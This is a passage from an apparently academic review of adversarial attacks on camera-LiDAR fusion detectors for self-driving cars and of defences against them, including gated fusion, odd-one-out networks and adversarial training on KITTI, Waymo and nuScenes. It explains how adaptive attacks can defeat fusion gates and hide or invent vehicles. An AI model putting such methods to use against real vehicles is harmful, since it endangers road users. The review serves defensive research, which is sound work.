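The paper gives no score for the matching pairs, so the experiment has no baseline. KITTI scenes also look alike, so a swapped image will sometimes show a car where the point cloud has one. Still, 91% is hard to explain unless AVOD relies mostly on the LiDAR. Cheng and colleagues found the same tendency in newer fusion models on nuScenes, where randomising LiDAR points reduced accuracy much more than randomising pixels did.

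The detectors of Wang and colleagues appeared to depend more on the image. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to a model assembled from existing parts, but the task may explain it better. Wang and colleagues' detectors drew two-dimensional boxes in the image, whereas AVOD has to place boxes in three dimensions. On the two-dimensional task, the camera-only version scored higher (mAP 0.322) than the LiDAR-only version (0.238).

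It may seem odd that a detector so indifferent to the wrong image loses 94% of its vehicles to a slightly altered one. The two experiments measure different things, as a simple example shows. Suppose a detector computes

$$\text{score} = 0.9\,L + 0.1\,I$$

and reports a car when the score is positive. $L$ is the evidence from the LiDAR and $I$ the evidence from the image, and on ordinary data both lie between −1 and 1. If the LiDAR clearly records a car, $L$ is 1 and the score is at least 0.8 whatever ordinary image we supply. In a swap experiment this detector would seem to ignore its camera. But an attacker who can drive $I$ to −10 brings the score down to −0.1, and the car disappears.

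Swapping images shows how much the output depends on typical image content. An attack can also push image features outside their normal range, and AVOD's fusion by averaging doesn't limit how far they move. Two later studies of attacks on both sensors also suggest that the image input is a weakness. Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, found that the image contributed more to their attacks' success than the LiDAR did. Tu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, traced successful attacks mainly to image features that are easy to corrupt.

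Creating a false object took more distortion than hiding a real one, with a median per pixel of over 1.3 compared with about 0.28. Park and colleagues see this as further evidence that AVOD favours LiDAR. We are less sure, because the point cloud conflicts with the altered image in both cases. It contains the car that the attack hides and lacks the car that the attack adds. The gap may be due as much to the false-object attack having to succeed at both stages of the detector.

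### Four defences against the same attacks

Park and colleagues then trained four defended versions of AVOD and attacked them on the same vehicle samples. For the first version, they applied a standard set of distortions, including fog and snow, to every training image. The second and third used the MaxSSN loss, one with LEL and one without, following Kim and Ghosh's specifications. The fourth used adversarial training. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better.

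| Defence | Disappearance | False objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Training on weather and other distortions | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| MaxSSN | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| MaxSSN with LEL | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Adversarial training | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Training on distortions made almost no difference. MaxSSN did little better, although it helped greatly against Gaussian noise. We would expect roughly this from the comparison of random and chosen perturbations. Adversarial training prevented the most disappearances, but the attack still hid nearly two-thirds of vehicles.

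The adversarial training follows a method that Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, designed for camera-only detectors. A detector's training loss has one part for the class of each object and another for the position of its box, and an attack can try to raise either. Zhang and Wang found that the gradients of the two parts often point in different directions, so an attack on their sum can partly work against itself. Their method keeps the two attacks apart. For each training image, it goes through these steps:

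1. Pick a random starting point within the bound ε of the original image.
2. From there, take one FGSM step that raises the classification loss, keeping every pixel within the bound.
3. From the same starting point, do the same for the localisation loss.
4. Compute the total loss on both altered images and keep the image with the larger one.
5. Update the network's weights on that image.

The tests used PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs with 20 object classes, and attacks with ε = 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary detector's mAP fell from 72.1 on clean images to 1.5 under an attack on the classification loss and 0.0 under an attack on the localisation loss. After the new training, the detector scored 29.1 and 31.9 under the same attacks, but only 48.0 on clean images. Adversarial training on the summed loss did worse on all three measures, scoring 18.3 and 27.2 under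 attack and 38.7 on clean images.

That advantage disappeared in a stronger test. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) repeated the comparison using PGD attacks with steps of ε/4, whereas earlier evaluations had used steps as large as ε. Under the classification attack, the same type of detector scored 19.6 with Zhang and Wang's method and 20.7 with training on the summed loss.

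Changing the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, helped far more. Li and colleagues started from backbones that had already been adversarially trained on a large set of labelled images. For a more modern detector trained with Zhang and Wang's method, this raised the score under the classification attack from 18.2 to 30.8 and the clean score from 60.0 to 70.0. Park and colleagues had called the method they used preliminary and hoped for better ones. These results give some support to that hope, though only for detectors without LiDAR.

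It is also unclear how closely the adversarially trained AVOD follows the original recipe. AVOD has five losses across its two stages, and Park and colleagues don't explain how they grouped these losses, what bound they used, or whether they altered the point cloud during training.

### Why LEL might help more against false objects

Adding LEL to MaxSSN lowered the attack success rate by 7 percentage points for disappearance and by 42 for false objects. Park and colleagues report this difference but don't explain it, so the explanation that follows is an inference from the layer's design.

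Unlike averaging, LEL can give the image almost no weight in some fused channels, so an image attack can barely change them. Suppose the detector reports a car only when three fused channels are all high, and the image can affect two of them. An attacker can hide a car by lowering either of those two, but inventing a car requires all three to be high, and the third depends only on the LiDAR. Real detectors aren't this strict, but if they need several kinds of evidence together to detect an object, protecting a few channels will hinder attacks that create false objects more than attacks that hide real ones.

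The false-object attack may instead have failed because its search got stuck, even though a suitable image existed. LEL sets negative values to zero, and a channel held at zero passes no gradient back to the image. An attacker trying to switch on inactive channels would therefore get little guidance on how to change the pixels, while one trying to switch off active channels would still get plenty. Testing an adaptive attack designed around the layer could show which explanation is right, but Park and colleagues describe none. They also did not test LEL without MaxSSN or combine it with adversarial training. The combination would have been worth trying because LEL and adversarial training each gave the best result against a different attack.

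### Limits of the test

Park and colleagues state that AP on clean images fell for both MaxSSN versions and after adversarial training, but they give no figures. For the MaxSSN versions, they matched the accuracy that Kim and Ghosh had published, so a fair estimate is a drop of roughly 6 to 8 points at moderate difficulty. For adversarial training, we have only the camera-only results, where the loss was much larger. Park and colleagues also do not explain how they counted vehicles that a defended detector had already missed before the attack, which could shift the success rates in either direction.

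The success rates are also hard to interpret because Park and colleagues give the median distortion only for the undefended detector. The attack has no fixed bound on distortion, so a defence might work by forcing the attacker to make larger and more visible changes, which the success rate alone would not show.

They don't say whether they optimised the attacks afresh for each defended version. The success rate of 0.92 after training on distortions suggests they did, since small changes computed for one network usually work less well on another. Even so, an attack's settings can decide the result. One defence for camera-only detectors had a published score of 41.5 under attack, and Li and colleagues reduced it to 0.7 by changing only the attack's step size.

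The experiment covers only one detector, AVOD, and only attacks on its camera images. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single detector and attribute this to a shortage of open-source models. Cheng and colleagues later described AVOD as an early design that uses a single camera view. The restriction to image attacks matters more for judging the defences. MaxSSN works by changing how much the detector relies on each sensor, and Wang and colleagues found that training against attacks on one sensor can make a detector more vulnerable through the other. A test that attacks only the image therefore cannot show whether a defence has removed a weakness or moved it to the LiDAR.

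Park and colleagues did not test the universal patch on any of the defended versions. It is the closest of their attacks to something a person could print, but it is still pasted into the image by software. They ran the algorithm on KITTI's validation images and mention no separate set for scoring, so part of the 64% may come from fitting the patch to those particular vehicles. The defence results don't carry over to the patch, because its pixels can take any value, whereas adversarial training of the kind Zhang and Wang proposed prepares a detector for small changes spread across the whole image.

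## Fusion layers that find and exclude the altered sensor

LEL's weights are fixed after training, so the detector relies on each sensor to the same degree whether or not someone has altered that sensor's data. Other fusion layers compute new weights for every input. If the image is ruined and the point cloud is intact, such a layer should pass on the LiDAR features and suppress the camera's, but it must first work out which sensor's data is wrong.

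### Gated fusion

Kim, Koh and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Deep Multi-modal Learning Based on Gated Information Fusion Network*, gave each sensor a gate. Their detector draws two-dimensional boxes and takes two inputs, a camera image and a LiDAR image made by projecting the point cloud into the camera's view. Separate networks extract feature maps $F_1$ and $F_2$, from which the fusion layer computes a weight map for each sensor:

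$$w_1 = \sigma(C_1 * [F_1, F_2] + b_1), \qquad w_2 = \sigma(C_2 * [F_1, F_2] + b_2)$$

Here $[F_1, F_2]$ stands for the two feature maps stacked, $C_1$ and $C_2$ for small convolutions with offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$, and σ for the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each weight map holds one value per position. The layer multiplies all of a sensor's channels by that sensor's weight map, stacks the results and mixes them with a 1×1 convolution, as LEL does. The two weights need not add to 1, so both can be high in a clear scene.

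The training data has no labels for which sensor is faulty, so the gate has to learn its weights from the detection loss alone. To show it faulty inputs, Kim, Koh and colleagues corrupted one randomly chosen input in many of the training examples. They blanked the input, covered part of it with a black box or, for camera images, overexposed it or added noise. Blanking inputs made this an early case of training with missing sensors. After training, the average camera weight was close to 0 for a blank image, while the LiDAR weight stayed close to 1. When a black box covered only part of the image, the camera weights fell only in that part.

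For cars of moderate difficulty in KITTI, the gated detector reached an AP of 90.3 on clean data, compared with 87.0 for the same network with both weights fixed at 1. With a blank image the scores were 78.1 and 74.3, and with a partly covered image 88.1 and 78.5. The gate does not account for all of the robustness, because a plain early-fusion detector trained on the same corrupted data scored slightly higher than the gated one with a blank image (79.0 against 78.1) and with a noisy one (81.3 against 80.2). The gated detector also needed training on the specific faults it would face. Its score on noisy inputs was 73.3 when the training data included the other corruptions but no noise.

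Later detectors adopted the idea. *LiRaFusion* (2024), for example, combines LiDAR with radar and computes a separate weight for every channel, because radar is the noisier sensor. Attacks are much harder for a gate to handle than noise, because the gate computes its weights from the same features it is supposed to screen. In a detector that uses a camera, an attacker who knows about the gate can look for a change to the image that misleads the detector and also keeps the camera weight high.

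### The odd-one-out network

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Karren Yang, Wan-Yi Lin and colleagues, 2021) trains a separate small network to identify the altered sensor. The idea comes from "odd-one-out learning", in which a network must pick the one item in a set that does not fit with the rest.

Their KITTI detector also draws two-dimensional boxes, but it has three inputs:

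- the colour image from a camera
- a depth map made by projecting the LiDAR points into the image and filling some of the gaps
- a second depth map, which a neural network estimates from the two views of a stereo camera.

Each input has its own feature extractor, and the original fusion layer is a 1×1 convolution. Yang, Lin and colleagues first train this detector on clean data. They then freeze the extractors and replace the fusion layer with two new parts.

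One part is the odd-one-out network, $o$. It takes the features $z_1, z_2, z_3$ of the three inputs and returns four probabilities: that the image has been altered, that the LiDAR map has, that the stereo map has, and that all three are intact. With $k$ inputs there are $k+1$ probabilities, which add up to 1. The network learns by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log o(z)_{k+1} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log o(z_i^*, z_{-i})_i\Big]$$

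where $z_i^*$ stands for the features of input $i$ after an attack and $z_{-i}$ for the clean features of the others. The loss is small when the network gives a high probability to the right answer. If the image has been altered, a probability of 0.94 for "image" adds 0.06 to the loss, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. Labels cost nothing, because the attacks are made during training and the program knows which input it has just altered.

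The other part is a set of $k+1$ fusion operations, $e_1$ to $e_{k+1}$, each a shallow network. Operation $e_1$ combines the LiDAR and stereo features and never receives the image features. Likewise, $e_2$ leaves out the LiDAR map and $e_3$ the stereo map, while $e_4$ uses all three inputs. The layer's output is a weighted sum, with the odd-one-out probabilities as weights:

$$z_{\text{output}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o(z)_i \, e_i(z)$$

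On KITTI, both parts consist of 1×1 convolutions, which process each position in the image separately, so the layer can suppress the camera features in one part of the scene and use them elsewhere.

A single training update goes as follows:

1. Extract features from the three clean inputs and compute the detection loss and the odd-one-out loss, with "all intact" as the right answer.
2. Run a 10-step PGD attack on the image alone, aimed at the complete detector with its new fusion layer.
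3. Extract the features of the attacked image, combine them with the clean features of the other inputs, and compute both losses again, this time with "image altered" as the right answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the LiDAR map and for the stereo map.
5. Add up all the losses and adjust the odd-one-out network and the fusion operations.

This is adversarial training, but only of the last part of the network. On KITTI, the frozen extractors have 201.1 million parameters and the trained parts have 6.8 million, about 3.3% of the total. This leaves fewer parameters to train, but generating the attacks still takes a lot of computation. Each update requires three attacks of 10 steps, or 30 gradient computations, and each of these has to run back through a frozen extractor to reach the pixels.

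Freezing the extractors protects clean accuracy because the features of ordinary inputs stay the same, but it also leaves the extractors as easy to fool as before. The defence depends entirely on keeping the features of an attacked image out of the result, since it does not try to repair them.

A fusion layer that excludes the altered sensor needs a detector that keeps the sensors apart until late in the network, because in an early-fusion network an altered input affects the features of the clean ones. Yang, Lin and colleagues illustrated this with video classifiers that received five frames, one of them attacked. Accuracy fell from 73.5% to 67.0% when the network processed the frames separately and averaged the results, and from 70.9% to 22.5% when it merged them at the start.

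### One attacked image, step by step

Suppose a car is stopped ahead and an attacker changes each pixel value in the colour image by up to about 16 units, the bound used in the KITTI tests. The attack succeeds, so the image extractor's features at the car's location resemble those of empty road, but the features from the two depth maps still indicate a car.

At that position, the odd-one-out network compares the three sets of features and returns, say, 0.94 for "image altered", 0.01 for the LiDAR map, 0.02 for the stereo map and 0.03 for "all intact". All four fusion operations run. For simplicity, suppose each returns a single number, positive for a car and negative for none. Operation $e_1$, which never receives the image, returns +3, and the other three each return −5 because the attacked features reach them. The weighted sum is 0.94 × 3 − 0.06 × 5 = 2.52, so the detector reports the car.

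The example also shows two ways to defeat the layer. An attacker can target the odd-one-out network. If its probability for "image altered" drops to 0.6, the sum becomes 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2 and the detector misses the car. The attacker can also leave the probabilities unchanged and make the other three operations produce −50 instead of −5. Their remaining weight of 0.06 then brings the sum to −0.18. Because the layer greatly reduces the weight of an altered input but doesn't make it zero, the defence also depends on training to keep the fusion operations from producing extreme values.

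### Results on KITTI

The table gives AP for cars at moderate difficulty. In each of the last three columns, the attack alters only one of the three inputs.

| Fusion | Clean | Image attacked | LiDAR depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, ordinary training | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.58 | 3.57 |
| Mean, ordinary training | 93.6 | 12.6 | 3.16 | 3.08 |
| LEL, robust training | 71.4 | 3.95 | 6.83 | 9.39 |
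| Gating, robust training | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out network | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Same layer, random choice of input | 90.1 | 17.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Two-input detector without the attacked input | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

After ordinary training, one altered input outweighs two clean ones. Taking the mean does not help, because a single input can shift the result by any amount.

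The bottom row shows what a detector could achieve if told in advance which input to leave out. The odd-one-out network comes within 3 to 6 points of that. The same fusion layer fails almost completely when a random choice replaces the network's answer, so having several fusion operations gives little protection unless the network identifies the altered input.

With the new layer, scores on clean data fell by 2.9 points for cars, 1.6 for pedestrians and 2.3 for cyclists, although the paper's abstract describes clean performance as undiminished. In a second comparison, over three splits of the validation data, cars scored 91.3 ± 2.7 with the layer and 92.8 ± 1.3 without it, so the loss may be real but is no larger than the variation between splits. Either way, it is much smaller than the 24 points that Zhang and Wang's camera-only detector lost through adversarial training.

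When Yang, Lin and colleagues trained LEL on attacked inputs from KITTI, it scored 22 points lower than concatenation on clean data and also did worse when the attack altered the image. Fixed weights explain part of this, since a layer that cannot adapt to the input has to limit its reliance on all three inputs at once. But on EPIC-Kitchens, a set of kitchen videos with image, motion and sound inputs, the same method kept its clean accuracy and gave some protection, so the KITTI run may simply have trained badly. The paper does not explain the poor result.

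The kitchen videos also show where gating goes wrong. The table gives the percentage of clips in which the network named the right action.

| Attack and fusion | Clean | Image attacked | Motion attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred attack, gating | 30.6 | 22.7 | 25.2 | 26.3 |
| Transferred attack, odd-one-out | 31.4 | 24.5 | 25.6 | 27.1 |
| Adaptive attack, gating | 30.6 | 6.2 | 14.3 | 7.0 |
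| Adaptive attack, odd-one-out | 31.4 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 22.1 |

A transferred attack is computed on a different network, here a classifier with only one input, and then used on the fused model, so it takes no account of the fusion layer. The gate did nearly as well as the odd-one-out network against such attacks, but most of its protection disappeared once the attacker could optimise against the gate. Testing a gated detector only on noise, or only on transferred attacks, will therefore overstate its safety.

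The odd-one-out design has explicit labels for the altered input and a separate fusion operation for each case, while the gate has neither. Yang, Lin and colleagues did not test these two features separately, so it is unclear from the comparison why the odd-one-out design holds up better.

### What the detection rates show

The odd-one-out network was correct on 96.2% of clean KITTI inputs, 93.5% of attacks on the image, 98.2% of attacks on the LiDAR map and 98.0% of attacks on the stereo map. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The rates were lower on the kitchen videos, at 66.8% for clean inputs and between 73.4% and 88.6% for attacked ones.

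Yang, Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to redundancy between the inputs. On KITTI, each input is nearly sufficient alone. Detectors using only the image, only the LiDAR map or only the stereo map scored 92.9, 87.0 and 88.3 for cars, and a detector using all three scored 93.5. In the kitchen videos, the image is more informative about objects and the motion about actions, so the network has less overlapping information to compare.

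This makes KITTI's two-dimensional task a favourable test for the defence, which assumes that the remaining inputs are enough for detection. In three-dimensional detection, they often aren't. BEVFusion, for example, scores far lower on nuScenes with the camera alone than with both sensors, so excluding its LiDAR would greatly reduce its accuracy even when that was the right choice.

The high detection rates may also be due to traces that PGD leaves in the features, which a network could learn to recognise without comparing inputs. Redundancy would then matter less, and the layer might fail against a printed patch, which leaves different traces. The paper does not test this by training a network to detect attacks from one input's features alone. If such a network did nearly as well, comparison would contribute little to detection. The paper does report that a version of the odd-one-out network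 that compared the boxes predicted from each input, instead of the raw features, had lower detection rates on KITTI (86.8% for attacked images). The authors suggest that the raw features contain useful context, but they would also contain more of the traces left by PGD.

The attacks were adaptive and assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the odd-one-out network and the new fusion layer, a stricter test than much of this literature uses. But they were the same kind of 10-step PGD attacks used in training, and they aimed only to raise the detection loss. When the odd-one-out network is highly confident, its output barely changes with the pixels, so the gradient of the detection loss gives an attack little help in fooling it. An attack might do better if its objective also rewarded wrong answers from the odd-one-out network, or if it used more steps or other step sizes, which Li and colleagues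 found can be decisive.

Yang, Lin and colleagues tried other kinds of attack only on the kitchen videos. When they altered the extracted features directly, for instance, the network still classified 20.8% to 23.5% of actions correctly, compared with 31.0% on clean data.

### Why two sensors are not enough

With three inputs, a fusion layer can identify an altered one because the other two agree. A camera and a LiDAR alone cannot provide a majority. If the LiDAR features indicate a car and the camera features do not, someone may have hidden a real car from the camera with a patch, or used a laser to create false points in front of the LiDAR. Both attacks produce the same pair of readings, so no rule based on those readings alone can be right in both cases.

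The designer can choose which kind of error to risk. A detector that reports an object whenever either sensor indicates one will resist disappearance attacks through a single sensor, but it will also report any false object that appears in either sensor. Requiring both sensors to agree prevents those false reports, but lets an attacker hide an object by altering one sensor. An odd-one-out network for two sensors could still learn to recognise traces of an attack, or to exclude whichever sensor is altered more often in the training data, though neither method involves finding the odd one out.

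Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, also conclude that disagreement between camera and radar indicates that something is wrong but not always which sensor is responsible. To help identify the sensor, they suggest that a small model could predict the current scene from earlier frames and the vehicle's own motion. The sensor whose features deviated further from the prediction would then get less weight.

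They propose this but have not built or tested it. It should work best against an attack that begins suddenly, such as a laser that adds a car to an empty road. A patch on a parked car is there from the moment the car comes into view, so the earlier frames would contain the same error and the prediction could support the altered sensor.

The three inputs in the KITTI benchmark are also not fully independent, because the colour image and the stereo depth map both come from cameras. The tests altered the depth map after the stereo network had computed it, which no one outside the computer could do. To change that map, a physical attacker would have to change what the cameras record, which would probably change the colour image too.

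A printed patch might therefore alter two of the three inputs at once, though not always. Stereo depth depends on how far each point shifts between the two views, and an ordinary flat pattern shifts by the right amount. But the stereo network is a neural network, and a pattern designed to mislead it might succeed. If the car were then missing from both the image and the stereo map, the LiDAR map would disagree with the other two, and the layer could exclude the only correct input. The paper does not appear to test this. It limits its claim to digital attacks on one of at least three inputs, and leaves physical attacks and attacks on several inputs at once to future work.

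More fusion operations could cover some of those cases. A three-input layer would need seven operations instead of four to handle every combination of altered inputs that leaves at least one intact. The extra operations would help only if the odd-one-out network could recognise two altered inputs that agree with each other.

Radar is a more independent third sensor, and many cars already have it, but it may not provide enough information to settle a disagreement between the other two. When Zhou, Wu and colleagues removed 70% of the radar points from the input of one camera-radar detector, its mAP fell only from 0.575 to 0.559. This makes the detector hard to attack through its radar, but it also suggests that the radar adds little that could outweigh misleading camera data.

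### Fusion designs of 2025 and 2026

Much recent work trains detectors to cope with a missing sensor, which is half of what the odd-one-out design does. Each of the design's operations $e_1$ to $e_3$ is in effect a detector that has learned to work without one input, and the odd-one-out network selects among them. Training with missing sensors does not teach a detector to make that selection. When a sensor fails completely, the car's software can usually tell because no data arrive, but an attacked sensor keeps delivering data that look normal.

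*RobusTor3D* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) addresses sensor loss by making the sensors' features more alike. A language model writes a short description of each camera image, and CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, turns the image and the description into features. Training brings the image features of a scene closer to both its text features and its LiDAR features, so that one sensor can stand in for another. The detector then adds the combined image and text features to the LiDAR features.

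The tests used KITTI-C, a version of KITTI with simulated weather and sensor faults. In rain, snow, fog and strong sunlight, and with the camera and LiDAR out of alignment, *RobusTor3D* scored between 0.3 and 3.0 points above the best of three other detectors. On CADC, a dataset recorded in real snow, it led by 1.7 points for cars. Yang, Yin and colleagues also left one sensor's features out of the sum at a time, and report that their detector could still find some objects of every class while most of the others failed.

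In that last test, the experimenters specified which sensor the network should ignore. None of the tests included an adversary, and the design cannot exclude an altered sensor because plain addition always includes both. The text description comes from the camera image, so it isn't an independent third source, and an attack that changed the image could also change the description.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AG-Fusion*, added a gate to BEVFusion. They divide the bird's-eye-view map into windows, and within each window they use cross-attention, an operation in which the features of one sensor determine which features to fetch from the other. This gives two results, LiDAR features selected by the camera ($A_{c \leftarrow l}$) and camera features selected by the LiDAR ($A_{l \leftarrow c}$). A gate $G$ between 0 and 1 mixes them at each position:

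$$F_{\text{fused}} = G \odot A_{c \leftarrow l} + (1 - G) \odot A_{l \leftarrow c}$$

This gate cannot fully exclude a sensor, even at its extreme values. With $G = 1$, all the content comes from the LiDAR, but the camera still determines which parts of it to use. The later steps weaken the gate further. The network stacks the fused features with those of each sensor, applies a convolution, and adds the original camera and LiDAR features to the result. Liu, Xu and colleagues include this last step so that no information from either sensor is lost, but it also lets an attacker bypass the gate, because a change of Δ in the original camera features is added to the output in full.

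The paper evaluates the design on ordinary KITTI data and on 500 scenes of a working excavator, with dust, poor light and parts of the machine blocking the view. The AP for the excavator's bucket, measured in the bird's-eye view, rose from 52.6 with BEVFusion's fusion layer to 77.5 with this design. A fixed gate of 0.3 reached 67.5, so adapting the gate to the scene accounts for about 10 of the 25 points. On KITTI, the score for cars at moderate difficulty rose from 87.0 to 88.3. The paper includes no tests with a missing sensor or an adversary.

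Zhou, Wu and colleagues came closest to attacking a recent gated model when they blurred or distorted the camera images of five camera-radar models. One of the five estimates depth and has a gated fusion module. Under moderate Gaussian blur, its mean error rose from 2.04 to 10.15, while that of a depth model that concatenates features rose from 2.38 to 3.99. The two models differ in other ways, and Zhou, Wu and colleagues do not attribute the larger increase to the gate. They also did not optimise the blur against the models, and an attacker who did would probably cause larger errors.

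## Adversarial training of the whole detector

The odd-one-out design keeps an attacked image's features out of the result but does not make them less misleading. A more direct approach is to train every weight in the detector on attacked inputs, in the hope that the extractors learn to produce usable features from altered data. Wang and colleagues (WACV 2022) tried this with attacks on the camera, the LiDAR and both. Some of the resulting detectors were easier to attack than the originals.

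### Detectors and attacks

Wang and colleagues built four versions of YOLOv4, a detector that predicts all its boxes in a single pass over an image. They chose two-dimensional detection so that they could compare fused and camera-only detectors on the same task. The LiDAR data enters as two extra images. In the first, each pixel holds the depth of the LiDAR point nearest to it after projection into the camera's view. In the second, each pixel holds its distance to that point, which indicates how much the depth value relies on interpolation.

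Two versions are the early-fusion detector described earlier and its late-fusion counterpart, which concatenates the features of the two sensors. Of the other two, one uses only the camera and the other only the LiDAR. Wang and colleagues started from random weights because a network pretrained on photographs might rely on the image and ignore the LiDAR. They trained on a tenth of the frames in Waymo's public driving dataset and tested on 202 frames, one from each validation sequence. They repeated the experiments on KITTI and added the AVOD detector.

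All the test attacks use PGD to raise the error in the predicted boxes' position and size. An image attack changes pixel values. A LiDAR attack moves the points, and the program recalculates the depth image after each move. Each attack has a full version, which may alter the entire input, and a version that alters only what lies inside the boxes around cars.

Before adversarial training, the fused detectors were more accurate than the single-sensor ones and held up better when an attack altered one sensor. Early fusion withstood full-image attacks much better than late fusion, while the two were nearly equal under the other attacks. Yang, Lin and colleagues saw the opposite in their video classifiers, where early fusion collapsed. Their late-fusion classifier averaged the results from five frames, which reduced the attacked frame's contribution to a fifth. The concatenation in YOLOv4 does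 no such averaging.

Some of the apparent robustness may also come from a detector ignoring the attacked sensor. On KITTI, LiDAR attacks barely affected the early-fusion detector, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it made little use of the LiDAR data.

### Training with a single gradient step

Running PGD inside the training loop is expensive, so Wang and colleagues used a cheaper procedure that Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, had developed for image classifiers. For each batch of training images, it works as follows:

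1. Give every input value a random change between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss once, and move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Cut any total change larger than ε back to ε.
4. Update the network's weights on the altered images.

With ε = 2 and α = 2.5, a pixel with value 120 might have a random start of 120.7. If the gradient is positive, the step takes it to 123.2 and clipping brings it back to 122. If the gradient is negative, it ends at 118.2. Plain FGSM has no random start, so the network trains almost entirely on changes of exactly +2 or −2.

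Wong and colleagues showed how much this matters on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, with ε = 8. They attacked each trained classifier with 50 steps of PGD from each of ten random starting points.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no random start, α = ε | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step, random start, α = ε | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
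| One step, random start, α = 1.25ε | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step, random start, α = 2ε | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

They describe one-step training as equally effective as PGD training. In this table, it comes within 5 points of PGD training and takes less than a fifth of the time, provided the settings are right.

The zeros are cases of what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. According to *SORA* (2026), accuracy against multi-step attacks can fall to zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while accuracy against one-step attacks rises quickly. A network in this state looks very robust if it is tested only with one-step attacks.

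*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an early sign of the collapse. The attack step lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it, so the network trains on perturbed images that are easier than the originals. Wong and colleagues suggest checking accuracy under PGD on a small batch during training and stopping when that accuracy drops.

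Wang and colleagues trained for 25 epochs with the bounds given earlier, but halved the LiDAR bound to 0.15 metres for AVOD. They don't give the step size α or mention a check for catastrophic overfitting. Since they tested with PGD, a full collapse would have produced scores near zero even under weak attacks. They report no such scores, though a milder weakness from one-step training is harder to rule out.

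### The cost in clean accuracy

On unattacked Waymo frames, early fusion reached an mAP of 0.361 and late fusion 0.350, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for LiDAR alone. Adversarial training on full-image attacks cut the early-fusion score on these frames to 0.200, below that of the LiDAR-only detector, which image attacks cannot affect. The LiDAR-only detector would therefore have been a better choice if camera attacks were the only concern.

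Training on full-LiDAR attacks had a similar result, with early fusion scoring 0.301 and late fusion 0.295, both below the camera-only detector. When the training attacks altered only the LiDAR points inside cars' boxes, early fusion scored 0.338 and late fusion 0.331, so both kept a small advantage over the camera-only detector.

The table gives clean mAP on KITTI after each kind of adversarial training. AVOD's scores are for cars only and come from a different task, so they are not comparable with the other rows.

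| Detector | None | Image, full | Image, cars only | LiDAR, full | LiDAR, cars only | Both, full | Both, cars only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.441 | 0.346 | 0.380 | – | – | – | – |
| LiDAR only | 0.323 | – | – | 0.259 | 0.274 | – | – |
| Early fusion | 0.478 | 0.411 | 0.441 | 0.398 | 0.412 | 0.424 | 0.446 |
| Late fusion | 0.450 | 0.403 | 0.422 | 0.403 | 0.417 | 0.405 | 0.428 |
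| AVOD | 0.744 | 0.685 | 0.709 | 0.653 | 0.699 | 0.672 | 0.713 |

Every kind of training lowered clean accuracy, and in all 11 possible comparisons the cars-only version lowered it less than the full-image version did. The losses were smaller on KITTI than on Waymo; full-image training, for example, lowered early fusion's clean accuracy by 0.067 rather than 0.161. This may be because the KITTI detectors started from weights already trained on Waymo, which also means that the KITTI runs are not a fully independent repetition.

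Even so, every fused YOLOv4 detector trained on LiDAR attacks scored below the ordinary camera-only detector's 0.441. Removing the LiDAR would reduce performance far more in three-dimensional detection.

Park and colleagues used adversarial training as one of their four defences but did not report how much performance the detector lost through it. The AVOD row also gives a rough idea of that loss, about 6 points with full-image training, although Park and colleagues used a different training recipe.

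### Weaker against the attack used in training

After full-image training, early fusion was less robust to image attacks, except for very strong full-image attacks, under which every detector failed badly. Late fusion became more robust, but only to full-image attacks. Training on image changes inside cars' boxes did little to improve robustness to either kind of image attack.

Results for LiDAR were better. Adversarial training made early fusion clearly more robust to full-LiDAR attacks, whichever version of the LiDAR attack the training used. But when the test attack altered only the points inside cars' boxes, the original detector was more robust than any of the adversarially trained ones.

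Part of this follows from Wang and colleagues' measure of robustness, the mAP that remains under attack. A detector that scores 0.200 on clean data is unlikely to score higher under attack, while the original early-fusion detector starts at 0.361 and can lose 0.16 before it falls to that level. So "less robust" here can mean that training damaged the detector in general, even if each attack now removes a smaller share of its score. For safety, the remaining mAP is still the right measure to compare, since it reflects how well the detector performs during an attack.

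The camera-only detector went through the same one-step training and became more robust to image attacks of up to about 5 units per pixel, so one-step training alone does not explain the failure. Training a fused detector on attacks on one sensor seems to make the result worse, but the paper doesn't identify why.

The paper is also not entirely consistent on this point. Its main text lists reduced robustness on the sensor attacked in training as a frequent outcome, but the supplement, which covers KITTI and AVOD, concludes that this training can make the detector robust to attacks on that sensor. AVOD became slightly more robust to attacks on whichever sensor was attacked in training.

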